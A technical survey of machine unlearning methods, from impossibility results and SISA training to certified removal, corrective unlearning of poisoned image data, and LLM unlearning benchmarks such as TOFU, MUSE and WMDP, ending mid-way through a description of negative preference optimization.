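Many removal methods for neural networks use little or nothing besides the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that such a method cannot always come close to the retrained model.

Their simplest case is a learner that sets a threshold at the smallest positive example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both give a threshold of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 gives a threshold of 4 on the first dataset and 8 on the second. A removal procedure given only the original threshold and the example to delete has the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which cannot be close to both answers.

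The same thing happens with medians and support vector machines. For SVMs that allow no example inside the margin, Radić and colleagues prove that no such method can keep ε below any fixed limit across all datasets and requests while still producing useful models. They need the condition on usefulness because their version of the definition also passes the retrained model through the removal procedure, with an empty request. Without the condition, a procedure that ignored its inputs and always returned the same random model would satisfy the definition. Cauwenberghs and Poggio could remove examples from an SVM exactly because their procedure had access to the remaining examples.

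A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data than it needs for its predictions. With 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible positions, the threshold reveals about 10 bits of information about the dataset. To support deleting any 100 examples, the model would have to store on the order of 1,000 bits. Standard training discards this extra information, so an operator who may have to delete data later has to keep that information in the model or outside it.

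### Copies and near-copies

Researchers disagree about what the definition requires when the retain set contains something very similar to the deleted example. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered some images from three standard collections and added the altered versions to the training data. It then deleted an original, retrained the network from scratch, and used a reconstruction attack, which recovers training images from a trained model. The recovered image still looked much like the deleted one when the training data had contained similar images, but no longer resembled it when there had been none.

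They found something similar in language models, though without a retrained model for comparison. They fine-tuned small models on questions and answers that included 50 paraphrases of each target, then applied eight removal methods to the target alone. After removal, the answers of the smallest Llama model they tested to the paraphrased questions were still closer to the training answers than they had been before fine-tuning, in all but one case, where the method had damaged the model.

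Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining from scratch can fail to unlearn, because they take the definition to require removing all influence that the deleted example shares with similar ones. Yoon and colleagues disagree, arguing that both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to use information that is also in the retain set.

Yoon and colleagues' reading follows from the formula, because a retrained model has never used the deleted photo and must have learned anything about the photo's content from other data. Xu and colleagues have found a real problem, but it is in the choice of forget set. Their remedy for image models is to remove the most similar training images as well, which amounts to unlearning a larger forget set. Cao and Yang's idea of lineage offers one way to decide what belongs in the forget set. Altered copies that the operator generated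 from the deleted photo are derived data and belong in it, while a similar photo taken by someone else is independent data that the operator may still be entitled to use.

### An ability gained from unauthorised solutions

The definition can also require more than many people expect. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on step-by-step solutions that a competitor's model wrote for mathematics problems. Several AI companies forbid this use of their models' outputs. The developer's model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the competitor demands that the developer unlearn the solutions.

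The developer could train the model to refuse the questions in that dataset. Unlearning would then appear successful in a test on those questions, but the model would still be better at mathematics because of the unauthorised data. Yoon and colleagues call such a gain a *derived capability*. Suppose the model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions would solve 55%. Correct unlearning should then lower the score to about 55%, but not much further, because the developer is allowed to use the data that accounts for that 55%.

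The developer may not like this result, since the deleted data was useful. A method that removes the solutions but deliberately preserves the gain may be worth having, but it does not unlearn the solutions. Yoon and colleagues therefore want evaluations to test the ability itself on new problems and compare the scores with a reference model's. They treat the effects of poisoned data the same way. An attacker who hides a trigger in training photos wants the model to respond to the trigger, so the test has to measure that response rather than whether the model reproduces the photos.

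### The dispute over the word

Yoon et al. and Triantafillou et al. agree that retraining on the retain set is the right standard for deleting specified data, but in 2026 they disagreed over what to call this task. Yoon et al. prefer "unlearning", while Triantafillou et al. prefer "untraining" because they use "unlearning" for concept removal.

They define concept removal with a second, larger set. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ contain every training example of some concept or behaviour, and let the forget set $S$ be a representative part of it. The removal procedure receives only $S$, but its result should be indistinguishable from

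$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Removing a concept is the same task as deleting the forget set if the forget set contains every example of that concept. Otherwise, the unlearning procedure has to generalize from the examples it receives to those it does not, much as learning generalizes from a training set. In a model trained with differential privacy, for example, removing the concept of a cat requires a large change, even though deleting one photo of a cat requires none.

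The choice of task affects which tests make sense. Suppose an operator wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and membership inference can no longer identify the examples in the forget set. That is some evidence that the model has lost the influence of those examples, but little evidence that it has lost the knowledge, which it may have learned from hundreds of others. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss a method that stops a model from generating a given sentence but leaves it able to generate paraphrases. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the aim was to remove the sentence or the information in it.

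They answer two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that nobody has defined these terms precisely, so it is unclear whether the terms describe a procedure's input or its result. An operator may supply a few examples and end up changing nothing, removing only the influence of those examples, or removing a whole concept. The second objection is that each paper need only state its own problem clearly. They accept that coordinating a large field is hard, but think common terms would make results easier to compare.

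Yoon and colleagues instead distinguish deleting data from enforcing a policy. Someone who wants a model to "forget" bomb-making has to decide whether this includes general chemistry. If the model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, they have to decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels or the films based on them. Such questions cannot be settled by examining the training data. Yoon and colleagues would call these tasks suppression, editing, refusal or alignment, depending on the method and the aim.

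They consider five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe or unwanted knowledge is also a kind of unlearning | The goal is valuable, but its boundaries are a matter of choice, so it needs a different name and different tests |
| It is enough that the model does not answer | This is often enough to prevent exposure, but the influence may remain and come back |
| Nobody can afford to retrain the largest models | Difficulty does not change the goal; researchers should use a stated substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on the forget set, or claim something weaker |
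| The retrained model may be the wrong standard | Its faults are a separate matter from whether the data's influence is gone |
| "Unlearning" could remain a general term with qualifiers | This is a reasonable compromise if each qualifier implies a definite guarantee and a matching test |

The objection to using a retrained model as the standard matters more than the others because the whole definition depends on that standard. A retrained model may give a plausible but false answer where the original gave the true one. It may also give the answer that someone wanted removed, if the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning guarantees neither truthfulness nor silence, and that making a model abstain is a policy choice. This position is consistent, but it means that unlearning may not give people what they want. For example, if someone's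 home address appears on three web pages and the operator unlearns one of them, the model may still print the address even if the unlearning was perfect.

The groups also disagree about how to classify WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Triantafillou and colleagues list it as an example of unlearning, whereas Yoon and colleagues say it measures suppression.

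Concept removal is still judged against a retrained model, so it is more than a policy about outputs. But someone has to decide which examples belong in $S^{\text{full}}$, and the same questions arise as with Stephen King. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that people often cannot list the full set. They also exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which may arise from so many different examples that no natural subset could be removed. Researchers often don't know what a large language model was trained on, and their forget sets may contain texts that were never in its training data.

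### Corrupted data found only in part

When data is poisoned or mislabelled, $S^{\text{full}}$ can be well defined even though the operator knows only part of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing methods can repair a model in this situation. The right comparison is a model trained without any corrupted data. Retraining on everything except the corrupted examples found so far is not a good standard, because the retain set still contains the others.

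They corrupted image collections in two ways. In the poisoning test, they altered 1% of the training photos (500 in CIFAR-10). They turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right of each photo and relabelled these photos as a single class, so that models learned to choose that class whenever the white pixels appeared. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the photos in two similar classes. Swapping cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 affected 10% of the data, and swapping maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 affected 1%.

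They then revealed a random 10% to 100% of the corrupted photos to each method and measured accuracy on new photos of the affected kind. Retraining outperformed the other methods when all the corrupted photos had been identified. In the poisoning test, retraining did not improve accuracy when less than 80% had been identified. For example, if an operator found 350 of the 500 poisoned photos, the other 150 were enough to keep the trigger working. In the confusion test, retraining improved accuracy steadily as the share identified rose.

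*Selective Synaptic Dampening* shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It could repair a poisoned model when only 10% of the poisoned photos had been identified, and it took under two minutes, compared with about 50 for retraining. But accuracy on unaffected photos fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.8%. The results also depended heavily on the method's settings, and the method brought no improvement in the confusion test.

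Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where each kind of corruption sits in the network. For the poisoned photos, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set. In the confusion test, no parameter's ratio reached 200. A link between white pixels and one class may depend on a few weights that a program can shrink, whereas confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many weights that the network also relies on for other purposes.

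They repeated the poisoning test on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labelled by whether they show cancer. Retraining again did poorly until most of the corrupted scans had been identified. This time, a method called Scrub, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, also worked when fewer had been identified. PCam has only two labels, so pushing the model away from the wrong one pushes it towards the right one, and this success may not carry over to tasks with more classes.

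These experiments used image classifiers and simple corruptions, and the identified photos were a random sample of the corrupted ones. An attacker could make the sample misleading by making some corrupted examples much easier to find than others. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that the task may be impossible when the known sample is small and the corruption is hard to detect. More computing power would not help, because the operator lacks the information to tell which remaining examples are corrupted.

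Sometimes identifying a small sample of the corrupted data is enough. Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, studied graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the members of a social network. With only 5% of the corrupted data identified, their method removed its effect and recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data. It also performed better than retraining without the identified examples, using an eighth of the computation. Such methods remain exceptional. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the corrupted data has been identified.

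## Methods that guarantee removal

Several methods reach the same result as retraining from scratch, or provably come close to it, with less computation. Most require the operator to train the model in a special way, or store extra information, before the first deletion request arrives.

### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues developed an exact method that works for neural networks. They called it SISA training, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

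1. The operator shuffles the training data and divides it into equal *shards*, so that each example belongs to only one.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. The models exchange no gradients or weights, so each example influences one model only.
3. Each shard consists of several *slices*. The program trains on the first slice and saves the weights, then adds the second slice, trains on both and saves the weights again, and so on.
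4. To make a prediction, every model votes and the most common label wins.
5. To delete an example, the operator restores the weights saved just before its slice came in, takes the example out and repeats the training from there. The other models stay as they are.

With 20 shards, one deletion affects one shard, which is 5% of the data. If the operator collects $K$ random deletions and handles them together, the expected number of affected shards out of $S$ is

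$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

If ten deletions fall at random across 20 shards, about 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8 shards need retraining, because some deletions fall in the same shard. Retraining eight shards takes about 40% of the computation of full retraining. With 60 deletions, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining, which saves almost no computation. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, the advantage also disappeared above three deletions per shard.

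Slicing saves less computation than sharding. Suppose a shard has four slices and the program spends the same number of epochs on each stage. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or 10 in total. Deleting an example from the last slice means repeating only the last stage, which takes 4 units, but deleting one from the first slice means repeating all 10. The average across the four slices is 7.5. Even with very many slices, the average deletion takes more than two thirds of the computation needed to train the shard, so slicing makes single deletions at most 1.5 times faster on average. It also requires storage for all the saved weights.

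Bourtoule and colleagues tested the combination with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Dataset | Deletions | Speedup over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The speedups differ mostly because the number of deletions differed. By the formula above, sharding alone would give speedups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2, and slicing accounts for most of the rest.

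The loss of accuracy depends much more on the task. ImageNet has about 1,280 photos per class, so a model trained on one of 20 shards sees only about 64 of each. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes helped somewhat and cut the average top-5 loss from 16.14 to 11.77 points in another set of runs. Pretraining helped more. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network trained on all of ImageNet and used ten shards only for further training on CIFAR-100, the top-5 loss was under one point. But this arrangement does not allow efficient deletions from ImageNet itself.

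Operators can reduce retraining further if they know who is likely to ask for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company whose users in three countries asked for deletion at different rates, and grouped the data most likely to be deleted into a few small shards. Deletions then required retraining on fewer examples, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. They warn that such grouping could make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

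The guarantee is exact, but the retrained reference here is a new set of 20 models, each trained on its part of the retain set. A single model would have been more accurate, so the operator accepts lower accuracy from the first day, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

### Deletion from k-means clusters

Ginart and colleagues studied deletion from k-means, the clustering algorithm that repeatedly moves each centre to the average of its points. One of their two methods resembles SISA. It distributes the points at random among several groups, clusters each group, and then clusters the resulting centres. After a deletion, the program redoes only the group that contained the deleted point and the final step.

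Their other method relies on rounding. In every round, it moves each centre to the nearest point of a grid and saves the intermediate results. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 points with an average of 5.02, and someone deletes a point at 9. The average falls to about 5.016. On a grid with steps of 0.1, both averages round to 5.0, so the next round would have started from the same centre. If this happens in every round, the deletion leaves the model unchanged, and the program only updates its stored records.

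The program retrains from scratch if any rounded centre would have been different without the deleted point, or if that point was one of the starting centres. Cao and Yang's method could not handle the second case for k-means++.

Ginart and colleagues simulated 1,000 random deletions from each of six datasets and compared the average time per deletion with that of ordinary retraining. Rounding was 584 times faster on Botnet, which has about a million records of 115 numbers each, but only 2.2 times faster on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. With more numbers per record, a deletion has more chances to change a rounded value. Splitting the data gave more consistent speedups, from 13 to 71 times.

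On average, both methods produced somewhat worse clusters than ordinary k-means. On the smallest dataset, with about 12,000 records, the loss was 16% higher with rounding and 44% higher with splitting. On the other five, it was at most 12% higher. Ginart and colleagues suggested that rounding might also work for the gradient updates of neural networks, though this would require larger batches and fewer steps.

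### Certified removal with a Newton step

SISA and k-means deletion both repeat some of the training. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, instead calculate how the deletion should change the weights. Their method is for linear models, which base their predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs. They call unlearning that provably meets the (ε, δ) definition *certified removal*.

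In the simplest case, the model is a single number $w$, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 9 by least squares:

$$L(w) = (w-1)^2 + (w-2)^2 + (w-9)^2$$

The loss is lowest at the average, 4. After the deletion of 9, only the first two terms remain. At $w = 4$, their slope is 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10, and their curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 4. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to estimate how far away the minimum is:

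$$w_{\text{new}} = 4 - \frac{10}{4} = 1.5$$

This is exactly the average of 1 and 2, so one step gives the retrained answer.

The program doesn't need the retained data to find the slope. At the old minimum, the slopes of all the terms add up to zero, so the slope of the retained terms is the opposite of the deleted term's slope, which is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10. The same reasoning works with many weights. The gradient takes the place of the slope, and the *Hessian*, a matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of the curvature:

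$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $\Delta$ for the deleted example's gradient (including its share of any penalty on large weights), and $H$ for the Hessian of the loss on the retained data.

One Newton step is exact for least squares because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for classification, the curvature varies, so one step is only approximate. For example, a hypothetical model with a single weight gives every file the same probability of being malicious. If it trains on eight malicious files and two harmless ones, that probability is 80%. Retraining without one of the harmless files would give 8/9, or 88.9%. One Newton step reaches 87.5%, and a second reaches 88.8%.

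The second step matters more in large models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) analyses models in which the number of weights $p$ grows with the number of examples. For a fixed number of deletions, the error is of order $p^{-0.5}$ after one step and $p^{-1.5}$ after two. With 100 times as many weights, the bound on the error is a tenth as large after one step and a thousandth as large after two.

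### Noise to hide the remaining error

Even a tiny error in the weights after removal can reveal that an example was once in the training data. In the two-weight model from earlier, retraining without the second example leaves the second weight at exactly 0. If a removal procedure left it at 0.001, someone who knew how training worked could tell that a deleted example had moved it. Guo and colleagues use a similar case to argue that getting close to the retrained weights is not enough to guarantee removal.

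One method adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training, which moves the minimum by a random amount. Retraining would also include a random term, so an observer can't tell whether a small displacement came from that term or from an imperfect removal.

The amount of randomness sets a budget for errors. After each removal, the program calculates an upper limit on the gradient that remains and adds it to a running total. If the random term has standard deviation σ, the total may reach

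$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

before the program has to retrain. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.3. If each removal used up 0.001 of it, the model would support some 2,300 removals. A larger σ would allow more removals but make the model less accurate.

Guo and colleagues timed single removals on four tasks:

| Task | What the linear model works on | Removal | Retraining |
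|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Classifying scenes in photos | Features from a public network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Judging film reviews | Features from a public network | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| Reading house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

Supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy on the scene photos from 88.6% to 83.3%. Oddly shaped digits needed much larger corrections than typical ones, so removing them used up more of the budget. This fits Feldman's account that models depend most on unusual examples.

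Three of these tasks involve neural networks, but the Newton step changes only the final, linear layer. For the scene photos, the earlier layers came from a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and the guarantee doesn't cover removing photos from that collection. This is a considerable gap, since Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization happens in the earlier layers.

For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues trained the earlier layers with differential privacy, so the guarantee covers the whole network. At a total ε of about 0.1, their network was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for one trained entirely with differential privacy. Both models supported only ten removals.

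### Why one step is not exact for neural networks

Guo and colleagues say their method does not support non-convex losses. The Newton step gives the exact answer if training ended at a minimum, the curvature is constant and there is only one minimum. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

Changing the weights changes the curvature, so the step goes too far or not far enough. The curvature may be negative in some directions, and the step then leads towards a maximum. It may be zero in others, as it is along the second weight of the two-weight model, so Newton's method gives no reason to move that weight from 5. Even a step that reaches the bottom of the nearest valley may not match retraining, which starts from new random weights and may end in a different valley.

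The Hessian is also too large, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't use the matrix, and its analysis gives a higher limit on the number of deletions than earlier methods had.

Bourtoule and colleagues objected to certified removal even where it works, because they wanted deleted data to have no influence at all. The noise hides the remaining influence but does not eliminate it. For a small ε, the difference may matter little to the person whose data it was, but SISA and certified removal still offer different guarantees.

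### Noisy gradient descent

Neel and colleagues replace the Newton step with ordinary gradient descent, which needs no Hessian. After a deletion, the program starts from the old weights and takes a fixed number of steps on the retained data. It then adds new random noise to every weight and publishes the result.

The strongest version of their guarantee is for *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction and so have only one minimum. If $L$ is the largest possible gradient of any one example's loss, $m$ is the minimum curvature and $n$ is the number of examples, deleting one example moves the best weights by at most

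$$\frac{2L}{mn}$$

Each step of gradient descent then reduces the distance to the new minimum by at least a fixed factor. Suppose a deletion moves the minimum by 0.01 and each step halves the distance. Ten steps divide it by 1,024, which leaves about 0.00001, so the noise has to hide only that much. The next deletion adds at most another 0.01, and ten more steps divide the total by 1,024. The error therefore doesn't build up, however many requests arrive, as long as the dataset never shrinks below half its original size. Under Guo and colleagues' method, the errors do add up, until the program has to retrain the model.

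This calculation assumes that the operator keeps a secret, noiseless copy of the weights to start from. An operator who stores only the noisy weights starts further from the minimum and needs somewhat more steps per deletion.

Drawing new noise each time also limits what someone can learn by comparing the models from before and after a deletion. The (ε, δ) definition alone does not guarantee this limit. Neel and colleagues show that their two published models together satisfy differential privacy with parameters 2ε and 2δ. Guo and colleagues draw noise only once, during training, so their method lacks this protection.

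The noise affects every weight, so it harms larger models more. For a given number of steps, the upper bound on the extra loss is proportional to the number of weights and inversely proportional to the square of the number of examples. A model with ten times as many weights would need about three times as many examples to keep the same bound.

If a loss is convex but has flat stretches, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights so that the loss curves everywhere. In the two-weight model, this penalty would pull the second weight back towards 0 once its example was gone. A heavier penalty reduces the noise needed, but it also keeps the model further from the best fit to its data.

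### Limits on the number of deletions

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compares the deletion capacity of different procedures, meaning how many examples each can delete while the model stays accurate on new data. For a convex loss, $n$ training examples and $d$ weights, the paper's method can delete up to about $n/d^{1/4}$ examples, while differentially private training in general guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$.

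With a million examples and 10,000 weights, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give 100,000 deletions for a procedure designed for unlearning and 10,000 for one that only limits everyone's influence in advance. The unlearning procedure's advantage grows with the size of the model.

According to *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, Sekhari and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much data any procedure can remove while keeping the model accurate, even if the procedure can use all the retained data. People who withdraw are not always a random sample. If a hospital has 50 patients with a rare disease and all of them withdraw, no method can remove everything the model learned from them and keep it accurate for that disease.

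*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) uses an extreme case in a proof. Nearly all the examples are zeros, and the few others contain everything there is to learn. Once the requests delete those few, only zeros remain, so an unlearning procedure has to produce nearly the same distribution of models whatever the deleted examples contained. It therefore cannot be accurate for all the populations the data might have come from. The argument also applies to full retraining.

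### Requests that depend on earlier outputs

SISA's guarantee assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model's outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows that it can fail badly when they do look. Its counterexample uses a dataset with two copies of every example, split at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples it has trained on and a blank for all others. The system answers by majority vote.

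If the two copies of an example are in different shards, two of the three models give the right label and the system is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, only one model gives the right label and the majority answer is blank. The copies fall into different shards about two thirds of the time, so the system gets about two thirds of its training examples right.

Now suppose that everyone whose example the system gets right asks to have it deleted. SISA removes those examples correctly, but every remaining example has both copies in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would randomly split the remaining data again and get about two thirds right, as before. The deletion requests reveal information about the original random split, and the updated models still depend on that split.

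The same paper tested an attack on SISA systems of two and six shards, using real neural networks trained on three image collections. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they have trained on, so the attacker guesses that each example belongs to the shard whose model is most confident of its label. The attacker then deletes only examples that seem to come from the first half of the shards. After full retraining, the models from that half would be less accurate than the others 50% of the time. Under SISA, the proportion was far enough from 50% to show that the guarantee had failed.

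One remedy is to add noise to the votes so that the outputs reveal little about the split. Each prediction still reveals a little, so after a certain number of predictions the operator has to split the data again and retrain everything. The paper proves that this works, though by its own account the proven limits are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings. In the experiments, modest noise during training was enough to defeat the attack with only a small loss of accuracy, but a different attack might still succeed.

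Neel and colleagues' basic method does not have this problem, because it draws its noise after each request arrives. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* also lists Guo and colleagues' method as safe. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own criterion, since that method draws its noise during training.

### Non-convex models and scarce retained data

Researchers have since extended certified removal to non-convex losses. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) proposes returning the model to an earlier point in training, then continuing training on only the retained data. Rewinding further brings the result closer to full retraining but takes more computation.

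SISA's guarantee covers non-convex models because it doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. The largest network in Bourtoule and colleagues' tests was a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, while large language models have billions. An operator could in principle apply SISA to a large language model, but a system with 20 shards would need 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and would have to run all 20 to produce each answer.

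Another approach relaxes the guarantee. The usual definition protects against an attacker who has all the retained data. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider this unrealistic and assume an attacker who can obtain only what the system stores. A system that stores less therefore has less to protect and update.

Their method for linear classification therefore learns from a selected part of the data and stores only that part. They also extend the approach to more general classes of model. Deletion is exact under their definition, but that definition is weaker than one that compares the model with a retrained reference. The selection may have depended on an example that someone later deletes, and an attacker with the complete retained data might be able to detect this.

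Often the operator no longer has all the retained data. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) assume access to the trained model, the forget set and a small random sample of the retain set. In the example with 1, 2 and 9, the deleted value supplied the slope, and only the curvature came from the retained data. So Xie and colleagues estimate the curvature from the sample and scale it up to the full retain set. With a squared loss, they don't need the sample's labels, because the curvature depends only on the inputs.

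If the estimated curvature is 10% too high, the step is about 9% too short. The error is a fraction of the correction, so it is largest when the forget set was large or had pulled the model far from the retained data. Xie and colleagues prove that their method is *minimax optimal* for a squared loss, meaning that no method with access to the same information can have a substantially smaller worst-case error.

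Their result has two important limits. They aim to correct the bias the forget set caused, and do not require the corrected model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. They also assume the model has far fewer weights than there are examples in either the forget set or the sample, which rules out single deletion requests and networks with more weights than examples. They applied the method to Yelp reviews and the UK Biobank.

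Without any retained data, even this correction is impossible in general, as the proof by Radić and colleagues implies. For least squares, a small sample of the retained data can provide the missing information, because the correction needs only the data's curvature. For a threshold set at the smallest positive example, a sample would usually not be enough, because the new threshold depends on a single retained example that the sample may not contain.

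## Approximate removal from neural networks

The methods that come with guarantees rarely suit large language models, because the operator usually has only the finished model, the texts to remove and some other text. Most removal methods for such models therefore fine-tune the model a little further. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write the usual objective as

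$$\min_w \; L_{\text{forget}}(w; S) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(w; D \setminus S)$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set $S$. The second term rises if the model gets worse at the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is either the ordinary training loss on retained text or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's.

The retrained reference doesn't appear in this formula. If the forget set contains a typical cat photo, a model retrained without it would still recognize it, so raising the loss on that photo moves the model away from the reference starting with the first step. How close a method gets to the reference depends on its forget term and on when the operator stops.

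### A competition and three benchmarks

In 2023, researchers from Google and elsewhere organized an unlearning competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Nearly 1,200 teams were given a network that estimated people's ages from photos of their faces, and had to remove the influence of some of the training photos. The organizers ran each entry hundreds of times and compared the resulting models' outputs on the forgotten photos with those of retrained models. They also marked entries down for lost accuracy. Many of the leading entries first damaged the network, for example by resetting some of its weights, and then repaired it by training on the retained photos. By the organizers' measure, the best entries beat existing methods. This evaluation method closely follows the definition of unlearning, but it requires hundreds of retrained models, which is far too expensive for large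 language models.

According to *K-Bench* (2026), three benchmarks dominate the evaluation of unlearning in language models. TOFU, short for "Task of Fictitious Unlearning", has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Pretraining can't have taught the model anything about these people, so researchers can produce a retrained reference just by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set.

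TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, uses the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to wrong and right answers to a question. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but such a result shows only that the test found no clear difference. The 1% task has 40 forgotten questions, so the test can miss differences that it would detect with the 400 questions of the 10% task.

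The MUSE benchmark uses real text. A model must unlearn 889 BBC articles in the News setting and four of the seven Harry Potter novels in the Books setting. MUSE tests whether the model can still answer questions about the text, reproduce it word for word or reveal that it was in the training data. It also measures how well the model keeps its other abilities, and how well a method works when there is more text to remove or removal requests are repeated.

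*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced WMDP ("Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy"), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To avoid spreading dangerous information, its creators chose questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. The test had 3,668 questions in the paper's published version, down from 4,157 in the first draft.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Target | Retrained reference? |
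|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | The retrained model's answers | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | The retrained model's scores | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 25%, the score from guessing | No |

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) explains that WMDP has no retrained reference because the knowledge comes from the model's general training. Accuracy no better than guessing is a convenient target, but it isn't an estimate of what retraining would achieve, because a model that had never seen the hazardous papers might still use ordinary biology to answer some of the questions.

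### Gradient ascent

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \nabla_w L(w; S)$$

Gradient ascent uses the same update as gradient descent with the sign reversed. Training lowered the loss on the examples to be removed, so raising it again should roughly undo their direct effect, though not their influence on later training steps.

Gradient ascent also starts too slowly on well-memorized text and pushes too hard once the model has stopped predicting it. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the next token of a text it is meant to forget, the size of the gradient on that token's raw score, or *logit*, is proportional to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so the process doesn't stop on its own.

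When Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish, a result they call *catastrophic collapse*. Forget quality, which compares the model with one retrained without the forgotten data, rose briefly and then fell as well, since a retrained model writes normal sentences. On the task of forgetting 1% of the data, it peaked at the sixth step. An operator could stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when it comes, and recognizing it requires a retrained model.

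*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes two further problems, found in trying to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B. First, most words in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. If a character says "My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". Second, if the model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione" when naming Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less likely makes "Hermione" the most likely prediction.

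Plain gradient ascent is directed at the retrained reference only in that it is meant to reverse training. GradDiff adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which makes the model less likely to collapse. Neither method's stopping point depends on what a retrained model would do.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to slow the collapse. They started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats every forgotten answer as a rejected one and leaves out the preferred answer. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to a forgotten answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is

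$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where β is a positive constant. Unlike the objective of gradient ascent, this loss has a floor at zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight:

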